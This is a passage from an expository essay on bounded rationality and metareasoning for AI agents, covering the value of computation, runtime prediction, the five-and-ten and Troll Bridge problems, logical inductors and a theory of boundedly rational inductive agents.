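Hay and colleagues also modified Pachi, a strong program for the board game Go. Such programs evaluate a move by simulating thousands of games. The original version, called UCT, treated the choice of which move to simulate as a bandit problem. The modified version chose the first move of each simulated game by the value of information and left the later moves to UCT. If no simulation was worth more than a fixed threshold, it stopped and saved the remaining simulations for later turns. On a 9-by-9 board, it won 64% of games against UCT with 10,000 simulations per turn.

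That is well beyond chance over 1,000 games, although the figure reflects both choosing simulations better and saving some for later. The advantage was largest at intermediate budgets, because stopping early led to bad moves when there were very few simulations, and the saved ones helped little when there were very many.

### Uncertainty about the program itself

In these models, the agent knows what resources each computation uses and how the results relate to what the agent wants to know. An agent that has never used method B may know neither. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (Halpern and Pass, 2011) lets an agent be uncertain about both a program's running time and the quality of its output.

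In their main example, someone has to say whether a large number is prime. A right answer pays 10, and saying "pass" pays 1. A program that takes more than $2^{20}$ steps, or about a million, misses the deadline and costs the agent 10. The agent chooses a program $M$ by its expected utility,

$$\sum_{s,t}\Pr(s,t)\;u\big(s,t,M(s,t),C(M,s,t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the number, $M(s,t)$ is the answer that $M$ gives in state $s$, and $C(M,s,t)$ is the cost of running it. The agent is logically uncertain about the answer and the number of steps, so Halpern and Pass let both vary with the state. Some of these states are mathematically impossible, such as one in which a prime number is not prime. The agent needs them for the same reason that a logical inductor needs prices between 0 and 1.

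Suppose the agent is sure that B always gives the right answer, but thinks it will meet the deadline with probability $q$. A late answer is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so running B is worth $10q$. If $q$ is 2/3, the agent runs B and expects 6.67. If $q$ is 1/20, it expects only 0.5 and doesn't run B, and it will keep choosing not to even if B would have finished in a second.

One option is to run B with a time limit. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (2013) describes an agent that uses a "quick-and-dirty" test for primes and passes if the test hasn't returned an answer fairly soon. If the agent can stop B well before the deadline and still pass, it loses little more than the time it spent trying B, however slow B turns out to be.

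An agent can also ask someone about a program. Halpern and Pass define the value of computational information as the amount by which it raises the expected utility of the best program the agent could choose. If the agent now passes every time, learning of a program that is always right and always on time is worth 9. Learning whether B is such a program is worth less the more the agent doubts it, even though the agents with the most doubt most need the information. For example, if the agent gives B a 1/20 probability of being such a program and otherwise expects it to be useless, the information is worth 9/20, or 0.45.

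Such information may not change the agent's beliefs about the thing it wants to know. In another of their examples, a safe contains a secret number worth \$1,000,000, and the combination is a string of 40 binary digits. An agent that can try $2^{20}$ combinations has about a one in a million chance of opening the safe, so its attempt is worth about 95 cents. If someone tells it the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and will open the safe. The hint is worth almost the full \$1,000,000, even though it doesn't change the probability of any secret number.

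Halpern and Pass use the effort of analysis to explain why people tend to stay with what they have. When Harvard offered its staff new health plans, older professors who already had a plan were much less likely to switch to the new options than new professors were to choose them. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser, the economists who reported this, suggested among other explanations that people first decide whether to study the options at all. A professor who is fairly happy with her plan already knows what it is like, while a new colleague has to study something anyway. Similarly, two agents with identical beliefs about B may make different choices because one of them has already used A. That agent has less to gain from finding out how good B is, so its choice doesn't necessarily show a prejudice against B.

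### Where beliefs about an unused program come from

Halpern and Pass start from an agent that already has probabilities for B's running time and accuracy. The agent could get these from other people's reports, short trial runs, the records of similar programs on similar problems, or an analysis of B's code.

Analysing the code often gives only a rough idea of running time. Many practical problems belong to a class that no known method solves quickly in the worst case, although programs often solve large examples without difficulty. The same program may take a second on one problem and hours on another of the same size, and there is little theory to explain why. Hutter, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Algorithm Runtime Prediction*, learned to predict running times from records instead. (This is Frank Hutter, not the Marcus Hutter who devised AIXI.)

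Hutter and colleagues studied 11 programs on 35 collections of problems of three kinds. In a satisfiability problem, the program has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. In a mixed integer problem, it has to find the best solution under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers. In a travelling salesperson problem, it has to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They ran each program on each problem for up to an hour and recorded the running time. They then described each problem by up to 138 measurable features, such as the number of variables, and fitted models that predict the logarithm of the running time from these features. They tested the models on problems they had left out of the fitting.

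Random forests were the best models overall. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which groups problems by their features and uses the average recorded time of a problem's group as its prediction. The table gives the random forest's typical error for five pairings of a program with a problem collection, as the factor by which a prediction was too high or too low.

| Program | Problems | Typical error |
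|---|---|---|
| CPLEX | One collection from conservation planning | 1.05 times |
| Concorde | Round trips through randomly placed cities | 2.8 times |
| Minisat | Mixed satisfiability problems from competitions | 3 times |
| LK-H | A varied public set of round trips | 11 times |
| Gurobi | A large, varied public set of mixed integer problems | 15 times |

Minisat's running times on the competition problems varied by a factor of almost a million, so a threefold error is small. Even rougher predictions can be useful. SATzilla predicts how long several programs would take and chooses among them. It used an older method, ridge regression, whose predictions tended to be within a factor of about ten of the actual times, and it won five medals in each of the 2007 and 2009 satisfiability competitions.

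Ridge regression fits one smooth formula to all the data, and for a few unusual problems the formula gave absurd predictions. For CPLEX on the large mixed integer set, the average error in the logarithm of the running time was about 270 million, although the logarithms of an hour and a hundredth of a second differ by less than 6. This can't happen with a random forest, because it only averages recorded times. For the same reason, it can't predict a time longer than any in its records. Hutter and colleagues stopped runs after an hour and recorded them as having taken an hour, so a model fitted to these records can't distinguish a two-hour problem from a two-year one. They found that a better treatment of the stopped runs improved the random forests.

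Predicting running time well also took some computing. For Minisat on a set of hardware verification problems, a random forest given only the size of each problem was typically wrong by a factor of 13. Using a set of features that took 11 seconds to compute on average reduced this to a factor of 1.8, while Minisat itself took 834 seconds. The full set of features took 136 seconds and reduced the error only to a factor of 1.5.

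Some of these features came from trial runs. For satisfiability problems, Hutter and colleagues ran other solvers for two seconds each and recorded their progress. For mixed integer problems, they ran CPLEX for five seconds, even when they were predicting CPLEX's own running time. Every model also relied on records of the same program on other problems. So these results show how well an agent could predict A's running time on problem 1,001, but they don't cover a program that nobody has ever run.

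Hutter and colleagues come closer to that case with programs that have many settings. A setting might choose between two heuristics or switch an optional step on or off. A program with ten such switches has 1,024 versions. An agent could run 100 of them and predict the running times of the other 924, which are untried strategies, by treating the switches as additional features. Hutter and colleagues report that their models predict running times for new versions substantially better than earlier methods, even when the problems are also new.

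This works because every version belongs to one family, and the switches describe how the versions differ. If B comes from outside the family, the model has no switch for B. People use such predictions to choose what to try. They fit a model, run the setting that looks most promising, add the result to the records and fit the model again.

An agent also needs to know how likely B is to succeed, which the same methods can predict. In earlier work, Howe and co-authors ordered planning programs by expected chance of success divided by expected running time. If A has a 0.6 probability of success and takes 10 minutes, and B has a 0.8 probability and takes 20 minutes, then A scores 0.06 per minute and B scores 0.04. The agent would therefore run A first and turn to B if A failed.

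### Deciding how to decide

Metareasoning also takes computing. The computation in the first example had a net value of 0.03. If working that out reduces the gain by 0.01, the agent still comes out ahead by 0.02. If it reduces the gain by 0.04, the agent would have done better to act at once. The agent could first check whether working out the value is worthwhile, but that check also takes computing and would need a check of its own, so an agent that had to justify every computation before running it would never start.

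Good used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally decide what to compute before they act. Making that decision optimally is usually harder than the original problem. Wyeth makes a similar complaint about some current proposals in agent foundations. These proposals are meant to outperform every method whose running time grows like a fixed power of the problem's size, but they take exponential time. For a problem of size 50, that can be the difference between 125,000 steps ($50^3$) and about a million billion ($2^{50}$).

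Halpern and Pass encounter the regress in *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014). Calculating the probability that a program will finish in time takes computation, and so does thinking of alternative programs. They were exploring an approach in which the agent starts with a small set of programs whose behavior it knows and whose running times it can estimate well. The agent can go back to thinking at any time. B is not in the starting set, so the agent has to use computation to find and understand it.

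The usual reply to the regress is that the agent doesn't have to justify every level. It can follow a fixed rule that takes little computation and that someone has tuned on past cases, without checking each time whether the rule is worth following. Russell and Wefald designed their Othello program to have a low overhead. Hay and colleagues tried several stopping thresholds for their Go program, found that a threshold of one in a million worked well, and used that instead of having the program calculate when to stop.

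An agent can also do the slow part once and reuse the result. In the choice between A, with a sure payoff of 0.6, and B, which the agent can simulate at 0.001 per simulation, it never needs more than 237 simulations, so only 28,441 combinations of successes and failures are possible. The agent can work out the best choice for each combination, store the results in a table, and look them up in later problems of the same kind. Over 1,000 problems, it works out an average of about 28 combinations per problem.

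If we accept this reply, the regress stops, but we can no longer claim that the agent justifies its own choice of what to compute. A good rule is good because whoever tuned it had suitable cases to tune it on, and there are no past cases for B. A rule that runs long searches only when they have helped before will never run B, and following that rule produces no evidence against the rule. Hay and colleagues could choose a good threshold because they played 1,000 games at each setting, including the bad ones. So somebody has to run the computations that look like a waste of time, at least while tuning the rule.

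### Calculators and scratchpads

People extend their thinking with tools. Someone who can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in her head uses a calculator, or writes the partial results on paper so that she doesn't have to remember them. A theory of metareasoning should explain when using a tool is worth the effort.

AIXI provides no such explanation, because its computing power is unlimited. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for typing the correct product and loses 0.01 for using a calculator. If the agent gets 10% of products right unaided and 99% with the calculator, the calculator is worth 0.99 − 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.88. AIXI is logically omniscient, so it gets every product right unaided, and a calculator that it knows to be working can't change its beliefs. The two maxima in the formula for the value of computation therefore cancel, leaving only the cost, so AIXI values the calculator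 at −0.01 and doesn't use it.

It might still press the keys to find out whether the calculator is broken, which is a question about the world. But it has no use for a scratchpad as an aid to thinking, since it already has its entire history and can redo any calculation instantly. Wyeth credits Demski with convincing him of this and with naming it "the scratchpad problem".

Wyeth first tried to get around the difficulty with an AIXI that would think about thinking and send a few bits of advice to a reasoner with limited computing power. He gave up on this because AIXI's computing power left little of interest to say. In the example of the three roads, AIXI would have to know which road the weaker reasoner should take in order to choose the best advice. Naming one of three roads takes only two bits, so AIXI could send the answer instead of advice on how to find it.

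He thinks studying approximations of AIXI may be more productive. An approximation that runs only short programs for a limited time can't multiply large numbers, so it can learn something from a calculator's display. If it presses the keys a few times, it may notice that copying the display brings a reward, just as it might notice that an umbrella keeps off the rain. It would then use the calculator without any theory of its own limits. But it would have to try the calculator first, and the theory of AIXI gives it no reason to. Approximations closer to AIXI also gain less from a calculator.

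## What an agent infers about actions it knows it will not take

An agent that has never used a calculator has no evidence about calculators. If it knows its own program in detail, it may also be able to prove that it will never use one. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that has proved it will never use a calculator can therefore prove that if it uses one, it will get the right answer, and also that if it uses one, it will get the wrong answer. Neither proof gives it any information about calculators.

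This would be harmless if the agent had already ruled B out for good reasons. But an agent can also reject an action because of one of these empty statements, and rejecting the action makes the statement true.

### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a \$5 bill or a \$10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets. The world is a program that pays 5 if the agent takes 5 and 10 if it takes 10. The agent is also a program, and it has the code of both:

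1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets $x$, and if the agent takes 10, it gets $y$", where $x$ and $y$ can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, take 5.
3. Otherwise, take 10.

The agent takes the larger bill unless it can prove that the smaller one is better. If the search is long enough, it finds such a proof and takes 5, even though the rule looks sensible and one would not expect to find one.

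The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, anyone who can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S can also prove S itself. The axioms of arithmetic can therefore prove this only for the statements they prove anyway. For example, consistent axioms can't prove "if there is a proof that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3", because they would then also prove that 1 + 1 = 3. An article in the review Inference explains why this is surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything they prove is true, so one might expect them to prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for every S.

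Now let $P$ be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose $P$ has a proof that the search can find. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes 5.
2. The world pays 5, so the first half of $P$ is true. The agent does not take 10, so the second half is true as well, like every other statement that begins "if the agent takes 10".
3. So if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the axioms can prove it.
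4. By Löb's theorem, $P$ has a proof.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes 5.

(The ordinary theorem sets no limit on the length of a proof. A version for limited proofs covers an agent that eventually stops searching, provided the limit is high enough.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes 5 because it has proved that it would get nothing for taking 10, but that statement is true only because the agent takes 5. Searching for longer only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

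Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects otherwise. By the same theorem, both find the proof and cooperate if they search for long enough.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent which acts only if it proves $P$ isn't comparing its actions, because its designer has told it to wait for a proof of one arbitrary statement. Demski and Garrabrant concede something similar about their own agent, which takes the \$5 only because its program attaches that action to finding a proof. They therefore consider an agent that searches proofs from shortest to longest until it finds one about what both actions lead to, then takes the better action. In this simple world it takes the \$10, since it is very easy to show that taking the \$10 yields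 \$10. But if the world is instead a more complicated program with the same payoffs, an honest proof becomes longer while a spurious one hardly does, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

People don't seem to have this trouble. In a discussion of abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), Demski suggested that someone who knows she will take the \$10 may well have absurd beliefs about taking the \$5, such as that she would have to be blind to do it. Her absurd belief does her no harm because, unlike the formal agent's, it is about the worse action.

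### Keeping the agent from knowing

One remedy is to stop the agent from proving what it will do. Under the "chicken rule", an agent that proves it will not take some action immediately takes that action, so it will never find such a proof if its axioms are consistent. The rule also blocks the spurious proof of $P$. In step 1, the agent took 5 as soon as it proved $P$. Now the chicken rule might make it take 10 instead, and the agent can't rule this out from its axioms. Garrabrant adds that, given enough time, an agent with this rule will prove that taking 5 yields 5 and taking 10 yields 10.

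The rule has to cover more than statements about the agent itself. Garrabrant describes an agent whose exact copy faces the same choice, where both get nothing if they choose differently. If the agent disregards proofs about its own choice but accepts proofs about its twin's, it might find a spurious proof that the twin takes 5 and conclude that taking 10 would yield 0. It can also prove that the twin makes the same choice it does, so taking 10 would yield 10. If its program takes 5 when proofs conflict, both twins take 5, which completes the argument that the twin takes 5.

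### Conditioning on what will not happen

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs might value an action by the payoff it expects given that it takes the action. If the agent is certain it won't take the action, this expectation is undefined, because Bayes' rule would divide by zero, as it did for the cooperating twins.

As with the twins, a little uncertainty makes the expectation defined but doesn't make it reasonable. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of one in a billion to taking the \$10 and getting 10, and nine in a billion to taking it and getting 0. It then values taking the \$10 at 1, so it takes the \$5. Swapping the two probabilities would raise that value to 9.

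Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which the uncertainty comes from hardware. An agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and it would then be insane and probably come to harm in other ways. It therefore gives going right a low estimate, which is correct if only damage could make it go right. But an agent that goes left because of this estimate has learned nothing about the path on the right. Uncertainty about which problem it faces does not necessarily help either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case it considers 95% likely.

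### Logical inductors that explore

A logical inductor, the market-like reasoner designed by Garrabrant and colleagues, might seem to avoid these problems because it learns from experience, and it can assign probabilities to claims about the agent that uses it. Suppose an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It uses the inductor's prices to find the expected payoff of taking each bill, then takes the bill with the higher one.

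Garrabrant has described two major obstacles to this design. One is that the agent can't observe the results of actions it does not take. For example, a trader with most of the market's money might bet that taking 5 pays 5 and that taking 10 pays nothing. Each bet is conditional, so the market refunds it if the agent takes the other action. The trader's money holds the price for taking 10 near zero, so the agent takes 5. The trader's bets on taking 5 are accurate and the market refunds its bets on taking 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same every day after.

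*Passing Troll Bridge* disputes this argument as stated. Once a proof appears that taking 10 pays 10, other traders can bet enormous sums on it, because they can't lose money in any outcome consistent with the theorems published so far. They would then overpower the rich trader. But the essay also suggests that someone who controlled the order in which proofs appear could probably steer any given inductor to either bill. The obstacle is also more serious when the agent can't prove what its actions pay and has to estimate it from similar cases.

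The usual remedy is to force the agent to take each action occasionally. In Garrabrant's version, if the inductor gives an action a probability below some small $\varepsilon$, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it takes the one with the higher expected payoff. The chicken rule is similar, but it requires a proof that the agent won't take the action. Whenever the agent takes the \$10, the rich trader loses its bets. Garrabrant reports that the agent then settles on taking the \$10 on all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the days. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the exceptions are about ten days in a thousand, which cost the agent \$50 out of a possible \$10,000.

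Exploration works only if the agent can't tell beforehand when it will explore. If it could, it might treat exploratory days as a separate case and learn nothing from them about ordinary days. Exploring can also lead the agent into a trap, such as the frozen lake.

### Doing something once and being the sort of agent that does it

Demski and Garrabrant raise a different objection to exploration, which applies even when exploring is safe. In their example, an applicant for a security guard job meets an interviewer who is an excellent judge of character or can read the applicant's program. The interviewer wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if he could get away with it. If the guard steals only as a rare random experiment, the theft may be neither predicted nor punished, so he would learn that stealing benefits him. But if stealing were his policy, he would never get the job.

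In Garrabrant's numerical version, the agent receives the bill it takes plus \$100 times the probability its own inductor assigned that day to its taking the \$5. Let $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the agent takes the \$5 almost every day, the inductor assigns this a probability of about 0.99, and the agent gets about \$5 + \$99 = \$104 a day. If it takes the \$10 almost every day, it gets about \$10 + \$1 = \$11 a day.

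The inductor sets its probability before the agent acts, so on any day the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes. An exploratory \$10 therefore brings in \$5 more than an ordinary \$5 would have. The agent learns that taking the \$10 is better and switches to it, and its income falls from \$104 to \$11. It does not switch back, because each day taking the \$10 still brings in \$5 more.

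The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to predict the agent's move and copy it. With the payoffs from the game between twins, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. When the agent explores by defecting at random, the opponent can't foresee it and cooperates, so the agent gets 3 and learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too, and both end up with 1.

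In 2021, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved that when the environment depends on the agent's policy, a reinforcement learner that estimates the value of its actions can converge only to a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if it chooses only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Taking the \$5 almost every day is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get \$5 more by taking the \$10. Such a learner therefore can't converge to it, even though it pays more than nine times as much.

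### Troll Bridge

In the problems so far, the agent had too little experience of an action or experience of the wrong kind. In the Troll Bridge problem, which Sam Eisenstat devised and Demski popularized, an agent rejects an action that it may have taken successfully many times. The agent gets 10 if it crosses a bridge safely and 0 if it stays where it is. A troll under the bridge blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, and the agent then gets −10.

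In the simplest version, the bad reason is that the agent's axioms are inconsistent. The agent tries to prove what payoff each action gives and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Let $P$ be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose the axioms prove $P$, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. From the agent's code, it crosses only if it has also proved that crossing pays 0 or 10.
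3. The agent does cross, so the axioms lead to a contradiction, such as 10 = −10. They are therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the axioms prove $P$, crossing does pay −10, which means that $P$ is true. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove $P$.
5. The agent finds this proof. It also proves that staying pays 0, so it stays.

The decision not to cross is defensible, because an agent that acts only on proof can't prove that its own axioms are consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But the agent is also certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* reduces the story to a program that returns 10 for one action if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and 5 for the other action. It argues that we should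 trust our intuition that the bad outcome is not a real consequence of the first action.

A probabilistic agent should be able to weigh the risk. If it is 99.9% sure that the bridge is safe, crossing is worth

$$0.999\times10-0.001\times10=9.98.$$

Suppose this agent is certain of whatever its axioms prove and uses a form of the chicken rule, so that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero. Otherwise it crosses only if it expects more from crossing than from staying. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the axioms prove that crossing pays −10. The agent then expects −10 from crossing, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule, and if it did, the troll would blow up the bridge. Again, a proof that crossing pays −10 would make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and the agent stays. It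 would stay even if the explosion cost it only a millionth of a dollar, because it is certain that the bridge would blow up if it crossed.

The chicken rule was meant to prevent spurious proofs, but here it leads to one. Random exploration has the same effect if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as an experiment. Demski has argued that a logical inductor in this position might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

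*Passing Troll Bridge* examines which inductors would refuse to cross. An inductor probably refuses if its price for a statement jumps to 100% as soon as the statement is proved. The standard design can apparently fail too, because traders can bet without limit on anything proved. The essay therefore limits how many shares a trader can buy or sell at once and adds a wealthy "enforcer" that buys shares in successful crossings whenever their price is low. The agent would then disbelieve a proof that the bridge will blow up, and would cross anyway. The argument from Löb's theorem fails because a proof no longer guarantees that the agent stays. The enforcer tends to make money because crossings usually succeed.

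The modified market is technically not a logical inductor, although the essay's author claims that it keeps all the properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The argument relies on a result about gamblers that the author had not proved, and on the assumption that proofs of successful and failed crossings arrive without bias. The author calls the design "horribly hacky" and expects a proper solution not to need exploration.

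In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski raises a more general worry about such repairs. A repair that works only because the agent is slow to accept proofs would stop working if someone improved the agent's beliefs in the normal way, by making them follow logic more closely. Demski also distinguishes Troll Bridge from cases in which a learner that doesn't reason logically avoids the bridge because the troll punishes its experiments. Such a learner will cross if it starts out optimistic, while the agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross regardless of its initial beliefs.

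### Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

Garrabrant's other obstacle arises when an agent's payoff depends on what it would have done if it had seen something else. Suppose the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss and then takes either the \$5 or the \$10. If the coin lands heads, the agent also receives \$100 times the probability that a powerful predictor gives to the agent taking the \$5 on tails. The predictor has not seen the coin.

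| Policy | Payoff on tails | Payoff on heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the \$10 whatever the coin shows | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Take the \$5 on tails and the \$10 on heads | 5 | 110 | 57.5 |

An agent that decides after seeing the coin takes the \$10 whether it lands heads or tails. On tails it gets no bonus, and on heads it can no longer change what it would have done on tails. It earns \$10 on average instead of \$57.50.

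Demski and Garrabrant show that keeping a secret has the same structure. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability $p$ that it is high. Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she loses nothing by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, she loses only 25 cents each time.

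Updateless decision theory deals with such cases by having the agent choose a policy using the beliefs it had before it saw the coin or the card. A Bayesian agent can do this because its prior already covers everything it might see. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that a limited agent has to think of new possibilities over time, and it could not have planned for these earlier. A logical inductor also has no prior to return to, since its prices today are not yesterday's prices conditioned on a new fact. *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* describes an attempt to solve this problem. The attempt failed because the agent ignored what it had learned about which logical theory it was in, when it needed to ignore the results of computations.

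Beliefs about policies can help when the problem repeats. In the game where the bonus depended on the inductor's probability, the agent's income fell from \$104 to \$11 a day after it switched to taking the \$10. That fall is strong evidence against switching, but an agent that only compares the two bills day by day does not use it. An agent that compared a hundred days of mostly taking the \$5 with a hundred days of mostly taking the \$10 would see that the \$5 policy pays far more.

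If the agent's income changed when it changed its policy, and changed back when it reversed the policy, this would support beliefs about policies over beliefs about single acts. If income stayed the same however long the agent kept to a policy, the extra effort would have gained it nothing. One such comparison is not conclusive, because the predictor might have changed for some other reason. There may also be too many policies to compare, since 20 possible observations and two actions give $2^{20}$ policies, or about a million. For a decision that comes up only once, the agent can compare policies only through its model of the world.

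### What repeated play can settle

If an action brings the same reward whether the agent takes it at random or deliberately, then an agent that explores over repeated play will estimate that reward correctly. The agent can check this by adopting the action for a while and seeing whether the reward changes. A guard who adopted a policy of stealing would soon find out, but he might lose his job and be unable to find another.

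Demski considers a harder case, a repeated version of Newcomb's problem. A small box contains \$1. A perfect predictor puts \$10 in a big box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent then takes either the big box or both boxes. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of taking only the big box. On a physical view, the contents are already fixed, so the big box alone is worth $10p$ dollars and both boxes are worth $1+10p$ dollars. On a logical view, the prediction matches the choice, so the big box alone is worth \$10 and both boxes are worth \$1.

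If the agent is certain what it will do, both views give the right payoff for the action it takes, so its observations cannot distinguish them. Suppose $p$ is ½, so that the physical view gives values of 5 and 6. If the agent takes the big box and finds \$10, the logical view was right and the physical view was 5 too low. Whether this apparent evidence for the logical view changes the agent's beliefs depends on how the agent scores predictions about the action it did not take.

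Suppose the market starts with the physical view's prices. A trader who holds the logical view buys a share in the payoff from the big box at \$5 and sells a share in the payoff from both boxes at \$6. The agent then takes only the big box, which is full. If bets are conditional on the action taken, the market refunds the sale and the trader gains \$5. If bets stand whatever the agent does, the market must still value the share in both boxes. On the physical view, taking both would have paid \$11, so the price of that share rises from \$6 to \$11 and the trader's \$5 loss on the sale cancels the gain. No later round can show what taking both boxes would have paid in this one, so the physical view can persist indefinitely.

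Eisenstat at one point defended an agent that keeps believing the physical view. Such an agent might suspect that the predictor fills the big box only when the agent takes only that box as an experiment, and would leave it empty if the agent did so for the money. No number of experiments could refute this, because the agent would have to take only the big box for the money, which its belief gives it no reason to do.

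### Counterfactuals as the designer's assumptions

When we say that the agent in the five-and-ten problem should have taken the \$10, we imagine putting a different agent into the same problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out that to do this, we must already have divided the world into the agent and everything else. The agent can't observe that division from inside. Perhaps, then, there is no fact for the agent to discover about what would have happened, and its designer has to supply an assumption.

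The designer can do this by giving the agent random bits and promising that they affect nothing except its choice. As Garrabrant observes, the agent can then compare its actions as if someone had reached in and changed them, but only because the designer built that comparison in. The promise might be false. Suppose an agent plays matching pennies against an opponent who knows its probability of showing heads, but not which side it will show. The agent wins if the coins match, and the opponent always shows the side that the agent is less likely to show. The agent wins 10% of the time if it shows heads with probability 0.1, and 20% with probability 0.2. If the designer has assumed that this relationship is linear, the agent will always show heads, expecting to win every time, but it will always lose. It does best by showing heads with probability ½.

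As with an overestimate of B, the agent discovers that this assumption is false because the assumption leads it to act. It would not discover a false assumption that kept it from ever showing heads more than 20% of the time.

Demski describes Eisenstat as holding that beliefs about untaken actions are subjective, like prior probabilities. A few consistency rules limit them, but no procedure gives the correct ones. One rule is that if the agent takes an action, its belief about that action must match what happens. This is enough to solve Troll Bridge, because an agent can then prove that crossing leads to −10 and still expect 10 from crossing. It crosses, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

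Demski thinks this allows too much. He claims that if an agent's beliefs about what would follow an action differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose, and he says that Eisenstat came to accept the argument. But an agent that computes the value of an action from conditional expectations runs into the Troll Bridge problem again. Demski therefore wants the beliefs and the conditional expectations to agree in every situation that actually arises, but allows them to differ inside the hypothetical reasoning of a proof. Such an agent's beliefs about what would follow crossing and its conditional expectation would both give crossing a value of 10. If it supposed that crossing provably yields −10, only the conditional expectation would fall, so it would still cross.

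He had not worked out how to build such an agent when he wrote this. Benson-Tilsen had described a way to train logical inductors on counterfactuals, but thought it probably still produced spurious counterfactuals. A working design would be evidence for Demski's view if its estimates for rare actions stayed accurate after those actions became common. A proof that no rule can both learn the logical view in Newcomb's problem and cross the bridge would be strong evidence against Demski's view.

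## Agents that must test rival ways of deciding

The disputes over Troll Bridge and Newcomb's problem are about the value of actions the agent doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) leaves that value undefined. In this theory, the agent judges a way of deciding only by the rewards it gets when using it. If a way of deciding repeatedly predicts a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must eventually try it.

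In each round, the agent chooses one of a finite set of options, which may differ from round to round, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest reward in the current round and disregards later rounds. Only the chosen option has a reward, whereas the usual theory of bandit problems assumes that every option has one in every round, whether or not the agent takes it.

### Promises and tests

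A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for taking it. Procedure B becomes a hypothesis when paired with a promise, such as 0.7. Pairing B with 0.3 gives a different hypothesis that recommends the same options. The agent also estimates the reward it will get in each round. Oesterheld and colleagues judge the agent relative to a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit.

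They require first that the agent does not overestimate. If $e_t$ is the agent's estimate in round $t$ and $r_t$ is its reward, then the average

$$\frac1T\sum_{t\le T}(e_t-r_t)$$

must end up no higher than zero as $T$ grows. In words, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. This is a weak requirement, since an agent that always takes the worst option and expects nothing satisfies it.

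The other requirement concerns the hypotheses. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test set $M$ for the hypothesis is a set of rounds in which the agent chose the option that the hypothesis recommended. If $h_t$ is the promise in round $t$, the hypothesis's empirical record is

$$\ell_T=\sum_{t\in M,\;t\le T}(r_t-h_t),$$

the total by which the rewards in those tests exceeded the promises. A hypothesis that promises 0.8 and brings 0.6 has a record of −10 after 50 tests.

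The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the hypothesis's record, as it stands in the rounds of rejection, goes to minus infinity. An agent that keeps rejecting a hypothesis therefore has to keep testing it, because the record stops changing once the tests stop. The tests can become increasingly rare. An agent that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set is a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

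The agent does not have to test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects. If it expects 0.6 from procedure A, it never has to test the hypothesis that promises 0.3 from procedure B. But it can't ignore B altogether, because the set also contains a hypothesis that promises 0.7 from B.

Suppose B succeeds 80% of the time, independently from round to round. If a hypothesis recommends whatever B outputs and promises 0.79, its record rises by 0.01 per test on average, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimates are at least 0.79, and its average reward must eventually be as high. Unlike the pessimistic Bayesian agent, a BRIA therefore can't avoid B forever. It also has no equivalent of a dogmatic prior, because a hypothesis that recommends A includes no estimate of B's reward.

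To know whether it has followed B, the agent has to know what B recommends. The theory therefore assumes that the agent can run B, and requires it to act on the output. If A and B both recommend the coast road, a single drive can count as a test of both.

### Betting on digits of pi

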